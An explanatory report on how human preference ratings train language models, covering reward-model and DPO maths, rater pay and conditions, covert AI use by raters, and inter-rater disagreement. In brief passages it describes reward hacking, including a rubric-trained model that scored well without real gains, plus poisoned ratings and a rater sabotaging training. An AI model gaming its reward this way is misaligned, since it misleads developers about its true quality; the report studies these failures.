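# Training language models on cheap or unverified human feedback: how rating quality affects their behaviour

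## How do human ratings shape a language model?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge, but it may still ignore instructions or make up facts. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Raters may be contractors, crowdworkers or ordinary users, and developers check few of their judgements.

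A small group of raters can change a model a great deal. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, an early example of a model trained on human ratings, with ratings from about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

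### From the rater's screen to the tuned model

Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of preference pairs, contains a conversation about dating. The user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for others. One answer enthuses about board games and offers to invent a custom one. The other suggests activities such as dancing, hiking and cooking together. The rater chose the board games. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined part of the dataset and class this label as a plain mistake. (The user's "others" could just about mean other board games, but the chosen answer does not name any.)

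The record of a rater's click contains the prompt, the chosen answer, the rejected answer and little else. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes early work in which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred. Lambert also points out that "chosen" only means better than the other answer shown, so both may be wrong. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Every two answers in a ranking make a pair, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

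The record then goes to the reward model. This is a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced, so that it outputs one number for a whole answer instead of a next word. Write r(A) for the number it gives to answer A. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the link between such numbers and people's choices to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

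The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. Say that partway through training the reward model gives 1.5 to the dancing-and-hiking answer and 0.5 to the board-game answer. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of raters would pick dancing and hiking. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. OpenAI used this freedom to shift InstructGPT's scores so that answers written by the raters averaged zero.

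Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater had picked dancing and hiking, the loss would have been −ln 0.73, or 0.31. The rater picked board games, so it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the correction depends on the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the rater rejected, which is 0.73 with this wrong label and would have been 0.27 with the right one. Because the reward model already ordered this pair correctly, the wrong label causes a correction almost three times as large as the right label would. One such pair among tens of thousands changes little, but many bad labels that favour the same feature, such as sticking to the topic the user just named, change how the reward model scores that feature everywhere.

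The reinforcement learning stage needs no raters. InstructGPT was trained on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. It generated an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this way, a label on one question about dating can affect answers to questions that no rater saw.

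Developers do not let the model chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training score = r(answer) − β × ln(p_tuned(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_tuned and p_start are the probabilities that the tuned and starting models assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the tuned model's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the penalty is usually called the "KL penalty". If β = 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 2.0 has become ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23, which leaves a reward of 1.77.

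*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) says that without the penalty, language models often end up writing nonsense. This is an extreme case of overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

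The strength of the penalty also affects how far training turns a slight preference among raters into a fixed behaviour of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the ideal end point of this training, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry gap between their rewards is ln(55/45), about 0.2. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, then with β = 1 the tuned model would write A 55 times for every 45 times it wrote B, matching the raters. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the gap is multiplied by ten and the ratio becomes 88 to 12. If the 55% were mistaken, this model would be wrong far more often than its raters were. Real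 training need not reach the ideal end point, but it pushes the model in that direction.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, does not need a separate reward model. If rewards determine the tuned model's probabilities, the rewards can be worked out from those probabilities. The implicit reward of an answer is β × ln(p_tuned/p_start), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers' rewards are subtracted. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that can be computed directly from the preference pairs. Training on it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and does not require the model to write new answers. Pairs that the model currently orders against the label get the most weight, so a mislabelled pair has the same extra influence as it does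 when training a reward model. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and short dialogue.

### What "unverified" means for each kind of feedback

Crowdworkers do small tasks through an online platform. Their ratings are "unverified" in the sense that the developer sees which answer a worker clicked but does not know whether the worker read both. Casper and colleagues note that paying per example gives raters a reason to cut corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly give such work to chatbots.

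Contracted raters stay with a project for longer and follow detailed instructions. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a screening test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In the earlier summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues also compared a subset of the labels with researchers' own. Such measures are better evidence that a rater is reliable than that any single rating is right, because labels outside the checked subset go into training unchecked. Contractors also have to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, since the raters did not write most of the prompts themselves. Buyers catch some bad work. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer should expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

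A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user costs the developer almost nothing, and the user knows what the question meant. But the developer does not know whether the user could tell a right answer from a wrong one, or why the user pressed the button. The user also rates only one answer, so there is no pair for the Bradley-Terry formula to compare. Lambert names Kahneman-Tversky Optimization as a method for such single-answer ratings. Casper and colleagues warn that companies that take free data from their users may get ratings that are biased or even poisoned, meaning planted to corrupt the model.

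An AI rater is a language model that rates answers to a prompt according to instructions. Its ratings are unverified if nobody has compared them with competent people's ratings on the same kind of question. Yeh and colleagues report that such ratings can inherit faults from the underlying model, including biases and inconsistency. Lambert reports that many newcomers still use AI ratings because collecting human data is slow and expensive. The proportions of human and AI ratings used for the latest models are not public.

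### Noise rate, random error and systematic error

The noise rate is the share of labels that differ from the gold label, the judgement that a study treats as correct. If experts review 1,000 preference pairs and reject the rater's choice in 150 of them, the noise rate is 15%.

Random errors in ratings don't consistently favour one kind of answer. For example, a tired rater might click the left-hand answer when they meant to click the right-hand one. This error is random if it is as likely to favour a good answer as a bad one, or a long answer as a short one. Systematic errors favour the same kind of answer across raters. Stiennon and colleagues describe an example from an earlier project on summaries, where raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source text and the trained model copied heavily. The raters thought the model's summaries were good, but the researchers thought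 they were fairly poor.

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random rating errors, but not of errors that raters share. Suppose that answer A is better and that 20% of raters pick B by accident. The labels split 80 to 20, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln 4, or about 1.4. This gap is smaller than it should be, but A still scores higher, and more labels make the estimate of the gap more precise. Now suppose that B is a copied summary and that 80% of raters prefer copied summaries. The gap is again 1.4, but in favour of B, and more labels won't correct it. When each pair has only one label, random errors can still cancel across many similar pairs, but a shared preference affects all of them.

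The noise rate does not distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. In a set of 1,000 pairs, a rate of 15% could mean 150 scattered mistakes or 150 pairs in which raters preferred a longer but worse answer. For some pairs, the rate means little. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both answers gave harmful advice, and raters had to pick one arbitrarily because they had no "both are bad" button.

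### Which problems better practice could fix

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF into 13 "tractable" ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and 10 "fundamental" ones, which would require a method other than RLHF.

| Stage | Better practice could fix | Better practice could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | Unrepresentative raters; raters' harmful biases; deliberate poisoning; careless slips; raters who cannot see all the relevant facts; a skewed choice of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; answers that mislead raters; the trade-off between cost and quality; the trade-off between rich and quick forms of feedback |
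| Reward model | The difficulty and cost of testing it | Values that no reward function captures; one function for a diverse society; wrong lessons from correct labels; reward hacking (high scores without the quality they stand for) |
| Tuning the model | Unstable training; adversarial attacks; biases from the starting model; loss of variety; shifting data when both models train together; overfitting to the reward model | Failures on new kinds of input even after correct rewards; a tendency to seek power |

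These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and Casper and colleagues call the boundary soft. Careless slips are listed as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks would reduce them, although nothing will eliminate them. These slips are not necessarily random, because careless raters can err in the same direction, for instance by favouring evasive answers when their instructions set many constraints.

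The problems in the right-hand column of the first row matter most for cheap feedback, because paying for more careful raters would reduce them but not eliminate them. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues also give an example of how quick comparisons fail to record how strongly raters prefer one option. Raters always see that A is worth 1. They see that B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, although the raters' own values for B average 4.

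### Ratings beside checkable rewards and rubrics in 2026

For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a program. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20, where a program awards 1 point if the answer is 77. Code can be scored the same way by running it against tests. This removes rating error, though the test itself can still be poor. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can. It reserves learned reward models for work such as open-ended helpfulness, most of which no program can check.

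Developers can use rubrics for some of the remaining cases. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. An AI rater scores the answer on each criterion, and the developer combines the scores into one reward. The reasons for a rubric score are easier to inspect than the reasons for a reward model's score, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. A rubric is also only a proxy for quality. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model before training.

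Preference ratings have lost their central place. According to Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), the InstructGPT pipeline was the standard in 2022 and 2023. By 2024 open recipes started with example answers, then used DPO, then checkable rewards, and in 2025 DeepSeek R1 put reinforcement learning on checkable rewards at the centre. Several of the leading 2026 recipes train specialist models for different fields and merge them. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert thought some human preference data was probably still in use, with synthetic data playing a much larger part, and said that reward models are no longer the key target. Timbers added that DPO has largely disappeared from the leading recipes and that preferences now enter through the reward in reinforcement learning.

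Both were partly guessing, since the closed laboratories publish little about this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) confirms that workers on data platforms still help improve the company's models through "preference selection", but gives no quantities.

Researchers also still use human preferences to evaluate methods that no longer train on them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing using rubrics and automatic comparisons of its own answers, without collecting new human labels. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

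## Who gives the ratings, and under what conditions?

AI developers rarely employ the people who rate their models' answers. They pay vendors, which recruit the raters or pay other firms to find them. SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinational companies, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 vendors each. Some vendors, such as Appen and Telus Digital, are outsourcing firms that hire people to work for a client. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run platforms where many people work by the task or project. Twenty of the 30 vendors in SOMO's research have their headquarters in the United States, but much of the work takes place in the Global South, where wages tend to be lower.

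There can be several companies between a rater and the developer. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, has about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, according to The Nation (2025). Staffing agencies supply more workers, who earn about two-thirds as much as their coworkers because the agencies take a cut. An agency rater who finds an instruction unclear is separated from the developer by both the agency and GlobalLogic.

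Platform workers may not know who the developer is. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an out-of-work writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined Mercor and agreed to install monitoring software on her computer. Managers called the developer only "the client". She and several hundred others wrote sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria for a good answer, which other workers then reviewed. The project stopped without warning two days after she started. Her next job was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, and the introductory call began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Having just lost one project, she rated until she had to sleep. This is one person's story, and nobody measured her accuracy, but it shows why a rater might keep working long after her attention has faded.

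### What the work pays

Advertised pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily count, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median rate ranged from $24 at one platform to $300 at another. For English-language roles of all kinds, platform medians ranged from $12 to $160. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an even higher rate for attorneys. People who take the better-paid work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

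It is harder to find out what people earn. The best source for the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group that campaigns on the tech industry. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median hourly wage was $15 overall, $14.60 for part-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $21 for full-time employees.

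These rates cover paid time only. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay when no tasks were available. A rater who earns the median wage for the median 29 paid hours makes $435 a week. Eight hours of unpaid waiting in that week would lower the rate to $11.76 an hour. Only 22 respondents had worked out their rate with waiting included, and 73% of those believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

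### Time targets, training and reviewers

Many vendors set an "average estimated time" for each task. Of the survey's respondents, 69% had to meet such targets, and more than half of those felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A former worker on the platform Outlier had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback, although just reading 1,500 words takes six minutes at 250 words a minute.

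On some Outlier projects, a task expired at the time limit and the worker received nothing for it. A rater then earns more by submitting a guess than by finishing the check a minute late. Some avoid the choice. More than 60% said they skipped tasks or passed them on at least once in a while because the target time was too short.

The study's best-known figure is that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. The breakdown is less dramatic, because the 87% includes everyone except the 13% who answered "never". Such tasks came at least once a month for 37%, several times a week for 26%, and several times a day for 20%, so nearly half the sample received them every week. Only 15% thought their training was highly effective.

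Vendors' instructions sometimes make the problem worse. Google used to encourage raters of its Gemini model to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows that advice on a medical answer can judge the grammar and tone, but may give a high rating to a fluent answer that recommends the wrong drug.

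Vendors also employ raters to check other raters' work, and these reviewers are not always better qualified. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. Managers preferred workers to raise their average score by doing more tasks rather than appeal. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. Raters therefore have good reason to choose the answer they expect the reviewer to choose, which may increase agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

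The study has serious limits as evidence about preference data. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably reach people with grievances more easily than contented ones. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the form that respondents filled in, lists supporting worker organisations as one of its goals. The results are all self-reported, and nobody compared the workers' labels with gold labels. Respondents also included search raters, content moderators and technical writers, so an unknown share of them never compared two chatbot answers. The study also has small inconsistencies, such as putting the share of independent contractors at 23% in one place and 19% in another. It is good evidence that hurried rating by poorly trained workers happens at several large vendors, but it can't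 establish what share of ratings are produced that way or what share are wrong.

### Raters who use AI, click at random or pick the worst answer

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors who worked on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. On Project Lily, hundreds of people read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticize the answers, partly to catch flattery. Two of the three contractors said that people had lost work for using AI, and one of the three had lost work for this reason. That contractor shared what they said was a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work, and told Cox that they had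 "needed a little boost".

Reviewers on these projects look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software, which they describe as unreliable, and tell reviewers not to explain to a rater what made them suspicious, since the rater could then hide it. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, replied that its contracts "strictly prohibit" the use of language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. It gave no figures for how many people break the rule or how many of them it catches. Misuse is probably harder to detect in preference ratings than in written work such as critiques, because a rater who only clicks on the better answer leaves no text to check for a chatbot's style.

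The only measurements of covert AI use here come from 2023 and concern writing. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and summaries written by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new ones. It flagged 21 (46%) as AI-written at a cut-off of 50% probability and 15 (33%) at a cut-off of 98%. The researchers had also logged keystrokes as a check, and the classifier marked all five summaries that contained no pasted text as human.

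With so few summaries, even the lower estimate could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 45%. A larger follow-up on the platform Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI. The researchers then split 720 more workers into nine groups. Estimated AI use was 28% with no countermeasures, and 16% when they asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image so that its text couldn't be copied. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers whose speed or pasted text gave them away admitted using AI. Both studies used a task that chatbots did well and people found tedious. Neither measured AI use among people who compare answers, and both are too old to show the rate in 2026.

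Raters who secretly use AI don't necessarily give worse individual labels. In the Prolific study, the AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were also much more similar to each other. If many raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will share its mistakes, and a systematic error will look like agreement between independent people. The developer also pays for human judgment it doesn't get, when it could have asked the chatbot directly for much less.

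Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person either chose answers at random without considering them or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training, and doubted that it mattered much because hundreds of other people were rating too. Arithmetic partly supports this doubt. Suppose that 80% of honest raters pick the better of two answers. If one rater in ten chooses at random instead, the better answer's share falls to 77%. If one in ten picks whichever answer seems worse, it falls to 74%. A saboteur lowers the share twice as much as a random rater, but the better answer still gets a large majority. The danger would be greater if saboteurs concentrated on one topic, where they could outnumber the honest raters.

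### Does low pay cause bad labels?

Nobody can tell from the survey whether low pay itself affects the ratings, because the same people also had short time targets and thin training. Comparing a $15 rater with a $300 lawyer wouldn't settle it either, because any difference in their judgement could come from expertise. To isolate the effect of pay, an experimenter has to take people from one pool and offer them different amounts at random.

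Early experiments on Mechanical Turk suggested that pay did not affect the quality of work. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that better-paid workers did more tasks but did not do each one better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, meaning that workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than anyone else.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling errors. Everyone had accepted the job for 50 cents. Some then learned that they would get an extra dollar however well they did, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. Tripling the pay therefore improved detection by six or seven percentage points. Others were told they would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the errors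 that other workers had found. They also found 1.3 more errors than workers with no bonus, at lower cost because not all of them earned the dollar.

The same experiment suggests why the earlier one found no effect. Ho and colleagues told half their workers that finding a single error would guarantee the base pay. Among workers offered no bonus, the guarantee reduced the number of errors found by 1.5. Workers without the guarantee apparently feared that the client would reject poor work, and this fear improved quality about as much as an extra dollar of pay did. If so, higher pay helps when workers are unsure how good their work must be, because they have more to lose if it is rejected. Earlier experiments used easy tasks, or instructions that may already have made the required standard clear. Many raters in the 2025 survey were unsure of the standard, so higher pay might improve their work,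 but nobody has tested this on them.

Ho and colleagues tested bonuses for quality on four tasks and found that they helped only on those where workers who spent longer did better. Very small bonuses had little effect. Bonuses would probably improve some preference ratings and not others. A rater who spends ten more minutes comparing two answers about tax law may discover that one cites a repealed rule, while ten more minutes comparing two jokes may not change the rating.

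How a client measures quality also matters. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes an experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen that compared many incentive schemes. Workers in the control group gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer. One of these schemes cut workers' pay for disagreeing with others. This is reasonable when a question has one right answer, but when raters are asked for their preferences, it fines them for honest minority views and teaches everyone to guess what the majority will say.

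Instructions had a larger effect than money in the one experiment that tested both. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to judge whether 100 photographs of building entrances showed barrier-free wheelchair access. One group received a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another received precise rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Accuracy was 74.9% with the standard and 85.6% with the rules. It was 80.1% among people offered a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of £4.50, and 78.2% among those not offered one.

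The comparison overstates the benefit of the rules, though, because a researcher had prepared the correct answers by applying those same rules. A person who sensibly judged that a wheelchair could manage a ramp without a handrail was marked wrong. Some of the gain came from telling people how the researchers would mark them. Preference rating could easily show a similar gain, since a detailed guide can make raters agree with its writer without making the raters or the writer right about what users need.

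Time is the least studied of these factors, and none of these experiments set different time limits for the same task. Laux and colleagues found that people with a chance of a bonus spent 27% longer on each photograph, which suggests that bonuses work partly by getting raters to spend more time. Raters with a fixed time for each task cannot do this, so a bonus might achieve less for them than it did in the experiment.

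### How a developer could tell who is careless

Monitoring raises a problem peculiar to preference data: a rater who disagrees with an expert may be careless or may just have different tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how much this matters. In their model a rater attends to a fraction η of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. The rate at which the rater's labels match an expert's is then

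match rate = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how clear the choices are to both people. If the rater, when attentive, and the expert would each pick answer A 90% of the time, c is 0.64. A fully attentive rater then matches the expert on 82% of pairs, and one who attends to only 80% of pairs matches on about 76%. If each would pick A only 60% of the time, c drops to 0.04, and the two raters match the expert on 52.0% and 51.6% of pairs. No affordable number of checks would separate them. On three of four real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that can mean paying the expert to redo much of the job.

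Their alternative is to show raters some pairs twice and count how often they repeat their choice. If an attentive rater repeats it 95% of the time, someone who attends to only 80% of pairs will repeat it 86% of the time. That gap is much easier to detect, and detecting it doesn't require an expert. The check works well against raters who choose at random, but it fails against anyone who is wrong in a consistent way. A rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score, as would a saboteur who always picks the worst one. A rater who pastes every pair into the same chatbot might also pass.

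Liu and colleagues also compare two ways to tie pay to the results of such checks. A threshold contract pays a bonus above a set score, while a linear contract pays a little more for every improvement in the score. Both leave the developer worse off than if it could observe the rater's care directly. With four times as many checked labels, this loss falls to about a quarter under the linear contract, but only to a little under half under the threshold contract. These results are mathematical, illustrated with existing preference datasets, and assume that raters weigh money against effort as the model describes.

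The experiments that randomly varied pay or instructions used tasks such as proofreading and work with photographs, where a researcher could count the mistakes, so they provide no direct evidence about preference data. To measure the effects of cheap rating, a developer would have to give the same preference pairs to randomly chosen groups with different pay, time limits and training, then compare their labels with gold labels. The developer would also have to train a reward model on each group's labels, because the noise rate alone would not show whether the mistakes were random or systematic.

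## How often do raters disagree, and what does disagreement mean?

Most preference datasets have no gold labels, so researchers can't count rating errors directly. Instead, they usually give the same pair of responses to several raters and measure how often they agree. When two raters disagree, one may have made a mistake, they may want different things from a chatbot, or neither may have had an opinion before being asked. A developer would want to remove mistakes but might want to keep real differences in taste.

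### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two raters judge the same 100 preference pairs:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They make the same choice on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so their raw agreement is 70%. Some of this could be luck. Two people who never read the answers, but who each picked A 60% of the time, would both pick A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both pick B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They would agree on 52% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 48% the raters achieve:

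kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is very common. Two raters who each mark a random 90% of prompts as harmless will agree on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0. If each rater picks the left and right answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so a raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

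Some forms also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Researchers then often use a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", raters at opposite ends are four points apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Weighted and unweighted kappas are therefore not comparable.

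Neither measure shows how accurate the labels are. If every pair has a right answer and two equally good raters make independent mistakes, 73% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. If they share some mistakes, the same agreement implies lower accuracy.

### Agreement rates since 2020

Three early RLHF papers reported agreement rates between 63% and 77%. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 73% agreement among the raters who produced training data and 77% among a separate group who produced none. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. OpenAI screened its raters more heavily, but the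 companies' tasks also differed, so screening may not explain the whole gap. Carelessness can't be the only cause of disagreement, because researchers who knew the summarization task well still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, trained 33 graduate students for an hour and had them re-rate 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH dataset. Two students judged each pair, and they could answer that neither response was better. The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and picked opposite responses on 19%. In the other 22%, one student had a preference and the other had none. The weighted kappa was 0.40. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably lowered agreement.

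The same students also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that a student's higher-scored answer was the one the student had picked in the direct comparison for only 60% of pairs, so students agreed with themselves hardly more often than with each other. Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused large disagreements in one format did so in the other. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the question was asked or from students' own inconsistency, and could not have come from fixed differences in taste.

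### Why raters pick opposite answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of disagreement in preference data. It uses two datasets that had been public only with the raters' labels combined. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of 10,000 pairs and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

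In one study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a pair of answers counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences for opposite answers. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

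Random mistakes could produce figures of this size. If each of four raters independently picked the wrong answer 12% of the time, 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. The share of diverging pairs also rises with the number of raters, so it is a poor way to compare datasets.

To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each:

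| What the raters may have disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| What an unclear prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model was capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
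| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's virtues in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt, and the user could have wanted either.

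Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt play a part in over 75% of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. They also agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Two attentive raters may well disagree when one answer is seven times as long as the other, but a rater who is skimming may also choose by length. In almost a quarter of the pairs in the HelpSteer2 sample, an answer contains an error, and the most likely explanation for those disagreements is that a rater missed the error or underrated its importance.

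### How reward models score contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers nearly equal scores when people are split between them. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model. Some learned only from the majority's choice, others from every rater's label. On 500 pairs held back for testing, both kinds scored the two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

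Majority labels make this likely, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. Training on every label did not fix the problem, which is more surprising. One possible reason is that reward models must score pairs they have never seen, and the text of two answers may give little sign of whether raters will disagree about them.

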